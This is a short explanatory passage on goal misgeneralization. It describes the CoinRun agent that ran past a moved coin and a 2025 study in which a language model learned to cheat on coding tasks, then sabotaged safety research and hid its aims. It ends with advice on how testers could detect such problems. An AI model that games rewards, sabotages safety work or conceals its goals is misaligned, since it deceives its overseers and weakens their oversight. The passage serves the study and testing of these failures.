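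Experiments have since confirmed that the simpler problem occurs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels with a coin at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles just as well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a related effect in a large language model. They gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage safety research and hide its aims in other tests. Neither experiment shows that the network contained a separate inner search with its own objective, but both produced harmful or useless behaviour that the training reward alone would not have revealed.

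Testers would therefore need to let a model learn for as long as it will when in use, including in situations where the intended goal conflicts with other goals it could have learned in training. They would also need to repeat the tests as the model changes.
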